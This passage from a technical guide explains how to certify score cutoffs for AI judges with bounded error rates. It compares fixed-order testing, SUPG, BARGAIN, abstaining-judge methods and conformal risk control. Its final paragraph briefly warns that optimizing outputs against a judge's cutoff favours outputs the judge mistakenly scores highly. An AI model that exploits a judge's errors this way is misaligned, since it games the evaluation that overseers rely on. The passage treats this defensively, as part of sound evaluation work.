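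Alternatively, the auditor can test several cutoffs on the same labels and divide the 5% risk of a false assurance among them. With five candidates, each test gets a 1% risk. The chance that any unsuitable cutoff passes is then at most 5%, so the auditor can safely choose the lowest one that passes. More candidates make each test stricter:

| Candidate cutoffs | Risk allowed for each | Clean labels needed above a cutoff to show an error rate below 5% |
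|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 5 | 1% | 90 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 117 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 |

This method works even if the error rate rises and falls along the score range. The auditor can use the scores to choose the candidates, but has to fix the list before seeing any verdicts.

### Testing in a fixed order

Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order avoids dividing the risk:

1. Before labeling, list the candidate cutoffs in the order of testing.
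2. Test the first one at the full 5% risk.
3. If it passes, test the next one, also at 5%.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed.

The auditor can give a false assurance only if the first unsuitable cutoff on the list passes its test. If that cutoff fails, the auditor never tests the ones after it. The overall risk of a false assurance is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is.

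Auditors usually test the highest cutoff first and work down, because a useful judge should make the fewest errors at the top. In the running example, the first test covers band D alone. A 5% limit allows at most two errors among its 50 outputs. To show that the band meets this limit, the auditor must label 31 outputs without finding an error, according to the exact formula for a finite pool. Since half the outputs in the band are wrong, the auditor finds the first error after about two labels on average. The plan has then failed, and the auditor can stop with nearly the whole budget unused.

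Stopping is the right decision here because no cutoff in the pool meets the 5% limit. The error rate is 9.9% above 0.90 and increases as the cutoff rises. With a limit of 20%, however, the same order would give a poor result, because the auditor would stop in band D without testing the cutoffs at 0.90 and 0.95, which both meet that limit.

### Several starting points and score ranges

An auditor who isn't sure where the errors are can start testing at several different cutoffs. The auditor divides the 5% risk among these starting points, tests cutoffs in a fixed order from each one, and can use any cutoff that passes.

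With a 20% limit in the running example, the auditor could start one sequence at the top and another at 0.90, each with a 2.5% risk. The sequence from the top fails almost at once, but the audit can still succeed through the other one, which tests the whole pool. It passes if a random sample of 100 contains at most 12 errors, compared with 13 at the full 5% risk. Because the true error rate is 9.9%, splitting the risk lowers the chance of passing this test only from about 89% to about 82%.

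The auditor can also keep testing after a failure. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) proves that if the procedure tolerates k failures, the total risk is at most k + 1 times the risk per test. In the running example, reaching 0.95 from the top means tolerating two failures, so each test would get a third of the 5% risk.

When the highest scores are the least reliable, it may be better to accept only a range of scores and reject outputs both above and below it. In the running example, outputs scoring between 0.90 and 0.98 have an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 9.9% for the whole pool. This rule discards 200 outputs, but they include 55 of the 99 errors.

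Searching for such a range requires more protection than searching for a cutoff, because four bands give four cutoffs but ten unbroken ranges. Suppose the auditor wants to show that at most 10% of the outputs between 0.90 and 0.98 are wrong, and uses all 100 labels there. If the auditor chose this range in advance, it passes with up to five errors in the sample, and the chance of passing is 52%. If the auditor divides the risk among all ten ranges, it passes with at most three errors, and the chance falls to 18%. An auditor with 100 labels should therefore consider only one or two rules, preferably ones suggested by older labels.

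### SUPG

SUPG, which Kang and colleagues built for searching large datasets, introduced the combination of weighted sampling and a guaranteed cutoff under a fixed label budget. The user specifies the label budget, a target and an acceptable chance of missing the target. The target can be a minimum precision or a minimum recall, the share of all matching records that the search returns. In an audit of AI outputs, a matching record is a correct output.

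For a precision target, SUPG first uses half the labels to estimate an upper limit on the number of matches in the dataset, which rules out very low cutoffs. If at most 9,000 records match, for example, a search that returns more than 10,000 can't have a precision of 90%. SUPG then draws the other half of the labels from the remaining, higher-scored records. Both stages use the square-root weights described earlier, mixed with 10% equal weights.

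SUPG next considers a candidate cutoff at every hundredth labeled record and calculates a lower limit on its precision:

lower limit = observed precision − √[2 × ln(1/*a*)] × *σ* / √*m*

Here *m* is the number of labels above the cutoff, *σ* is the standard deviation of their verdicts, and *a* is the candidate's share of the total risk. The method selects the lowest cutoff whose limit exceeds the target. The pseudocode omits the sampling weights from this step, although the text describes a weighted calculation. An implementation should include them to correct for the excess of high-scored records in the sample.

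The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Like the textbook interval, the formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it then gives a precision of 100%. SUPG is also unsuitable for very small audits, because its candidate cutoffs are spaced so that 100 labels provide at most one.

Kang and colleagues tested SUPG on six datasets. Two were synthetic, with a million records each. In the other four, the task was to find images of hummingbirds (50 out of 50,000), video frames containing cars, and particular relationships, such as employee and employer, in two collections of text. The precision tests used 1,000 labels for the hummingbirds and 10,000 for the video and synthetic data. In every one of these tests, SUPG returned more of the matching records than equal-probability sampling with the same kind of guarantee. Across both kinds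 of target, recall or precision improved up to 30-fold. The gains were largest when matches were rare and the scores identified them well, whereas in most tails the right outputs are common.

### BARGAIN

BARGAIN, the method that Zeighami and colleagues propose, replaces SUPG's approximate guarantee with one that holds for any number of labels. They designed it for companies that process text with a cheap language model and want to limit its disagreements with an expensive one. For a precision target, the steps are:

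1. Place 20 candidate cutoffs at equal steps through the ranked dataset.
2. Starting with the highest cutoff, draw records at random from everything above it and label them one at a time.
3. After each label, apply a betting test of the kind described earlier, which remains valid however often it is repeated.
4. When the cutoff passes, move to the next one down, reusing earlier labels where possible.
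5. When the labels run out, return the last cutoff that passed.

This is fixed-order testing, so every test can use the full risk. It also puts the labels where they are needed, because it keeps sampling above the highest cutoff until that cutoff passes.

The betting test helps because verdicts vary little when precision is high, and the alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, does not use that low variation. With 50 labels and a 10% risk, Hoeffding's margin is 15 percentage points, so it could not establish a precision of 90% even if all 50 outputs were right.

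Zeighami and colleagues compared the methods with a 90% precision target, a 10% risk and 400 labels. They used four of the SUPG datasets and added four text collections, for which GPT-4o-mini provided the scores and GPT-4o the reference labels. The table shows the average share of matching records each method returned over 50 runs. The last column is for a simple method that uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides the risk among all the cutoffs.

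| Dataset | Records | BARGAIN | SUPG | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 855 | 89% | 59% | 47% |
| Court opinions | 1,000 | 84% | 76% | 40% |
| Screenplays | 1,000 | 73% | 44% | 40% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 1,000 | 86% | 55% | 40% |
| OntoNotes text | 11,165 | 88% | 49% | 3% |
| TACRED text | 22,631 | 62% | 34% | 2% |
| ImageNet hummingbirds | 50,000 | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Street video | 973,085 | 45% | 10% | 4% |

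On the four smallest datasets, 400 labels cover 40% to 47% of the records. The Hoeffding method's results almost match those percentages, which suggests it found hardly any matches beyond the labeled ones.

BARGAIN also has versions for the other kinds of target. When the goal was to agree with GPT-4o on 90% of the game reviews, it avoided 42% of the calls to GPT-4o, while SUPG avoided 3%. On the screenplays, that version avoided none, but a version with a separate cutoff for each answer category avoided 11%. For recall targets, BARGAIN gives up part of its guarantee when matches are rare, because it may ignore matches in score ranges that contain very few of them.

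SUPG met the precision target on all eight datasets, so its weaker guarantee did no visible harm in that comparison. It missed a recall target on OntoNotes. When the researchers changed the labels of 100 ImageNet records, it missed the recall target in more than 75% of runs, although the permitted risk was 10%.

BARGAIN's order of testing suits data in which precision falls steadily as the cutoff is lowered, as it mostly did in the six datasets that Zeighami and colleagues plotted. In the running example, its first candidate would keep the top 50 outputs, band D. BARGAIN has no rule for giving up early on a precision target, so it would keep labeling outputs there. An auditor with a 5% limit should add a rule to stop at the third error, which proves that the band fails and would appear after about six labels on average.

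### Judges that may abstain

Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to a judge's confidence. The judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough, and the developer wants to limit the share of those verdicts that are wrong. That share differs from the tail error rate because it also counts outputs the judge wrongly rejects. A developer who uses only the accepted outputs should calibrate the cutoff on those alone.

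In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge first assesses an answer from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and assesses the answer again. If its uncertainty is still too high, it abstains. Each attempt has its own uncertainty cutoff. The method tests every pair of cutoffs on a labeled sample and, among the pairs whose exact upper limit on the error rate is below the target, keeps the one that allows the most verdicts.

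The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets, half of them for calibration. With a 20% limit on the error rate, the judge Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on 7% of Natural Questions answers without web search and 82% with it. But each pair of cutoffs was selected by trying many pairs without correcting for the number tried, so the exact limit doesn't apply to the selected pair. The reported error rates stayed at or below the targets, but they are averages over 100 random splits of the data and don't show how often an individual pair exceeded its target.

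Dividing the risk among all the pairs, as described in an appendix, makes the guarantee valid. The table shows how often the judge then gives a verdict.

| Dataset | 10% limit, uncorrected | 10% limit, corrected | 20% limit, uncorrected | 20% limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

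Much of the loss comes from searching so many pairs of cutoffs. A calibration set of 1,000 can produce a million pairs, and showing that the error rate is below 10% would then take 160 verdicts without a mistake. It would take 29 for a single pair, or 86 if each cutoff were limited to 20 values fixed in advance.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, deal with judges that choose the better of two answers. The method averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, then chooses the loosest confidence cutoff that satisfies

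(wrong verdicts + 1) / verdicts given ≤ target error rate

on the labeled sample. With a 10% target, ten verdicts without a mistake are enough.

The experiments covered four judges and three sets of human preferences, with 1,000 labeled pairs for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With the 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Cutoffs chosen without the extra error gave error rates as high as 12.4%. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the smallest judge gave a verdict on 25% of pairs, compared with 10% under the uncorrected method. That method also used a cruder measure of confidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule.

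### On average or with 95% confidence

SCOPE aims for a weaker guarantee than the other methods. Its target applies to the error rate averaged over many calibration samples, so the error rate above any particular cutoff may exceed it. SUPG, BARGAIN and the corrected version of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limit the chance that the error rate above the chosen cutoff exceeds the target.

The difference between an average guarantee and a 95% guarantee is large in small samples. If a cutoff keeps 100 labeled outputs and the target is 10%, SCOPE's rule allows nine errors, while an exact 95% limit allows four. A cutoff with a true error rate of 12% would satisfy SCOPE's rule 23% of the time and the 95% limit 0.5% of the time. An average guarantee can suit a developer who recalibrates for every batch and cares about the total number of errors, but a developer making a single release needs the 95%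 guarantee.

The average guarantee also fails in some cases. Suppose a judge's confidence is unrelated to whether its verdicts are correct, and 20% of them are wrong. At least 11% of the time, the ten most confident verdicts in the calibration sample will all be right, and SCOPE will approve a cutoff for a 10% target error rate. New verdicts that meet the cutoff will still be wrong 20% of the time. When no cutoff qualifies, the judge gives no verdicts, so these cases don't lower the average. The error rate among all the verdicts given is therefore 20%, which contradicts Badshah and colleagues' theorem.

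Conformal risk control, the family of methods behind SCOPE, uses labeled examples to set a cutoff that guarantees a limit on the average loss for a new example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains that the standard proof requires the loss to only rise or only fall as the cutoff increases. The error rate among accepted outputs can do both, and the standard method can then fail arbitrarily badly.

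Angelopoulos shows that controlling the error rate is still possible if the choice of cutoff is stable. If removing one label hardly moves the cutoff in the ranking, the guarantee is only slightly looser than the target, but if the cutoff jumps far, the guarantee is much looser. A judge that ranks outputs well usually gives stable cutoffs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this approach with changing the loss so that it moves in only one direction as the cutoff rises, and with controlling the error rate at every cutoff on a grid. The grid method doesn't assume stability but usually requires a larger safety margin.

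### What voids a guarantee

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new outputs come from the same process as the labeled ones. Kang and colleagues tested cutoffs on data that violated this assumption. They used every label in the original data to choose cutoffs with 95% precision, so there was no sampling error, and then applied them to changed data. Precision fell to 77% on images with added fog and to 89% on video from another day. SUPG, which drew new labels from the changed data, averaged 100% precision on the images and 97% on the video.

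A new generator can change the error rate at every score, even if the judge stays the same. A new judge can score the same outputs differently, so a cutoff of 0.95 may select different ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* therefore calls for recalibration after any change to the task, the answering model or the judge. But when the researchers repeated the web searches three months later, the average error rate stayed within the target on both datasets they checked, even though most of the top results were different.

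Optimizing outputs against the cutoff, through best-of-*n* selection or training, is more dangerous because it favors outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly. After either change, the auditor has to certify the cutoff again with gold labels from the new outputs.
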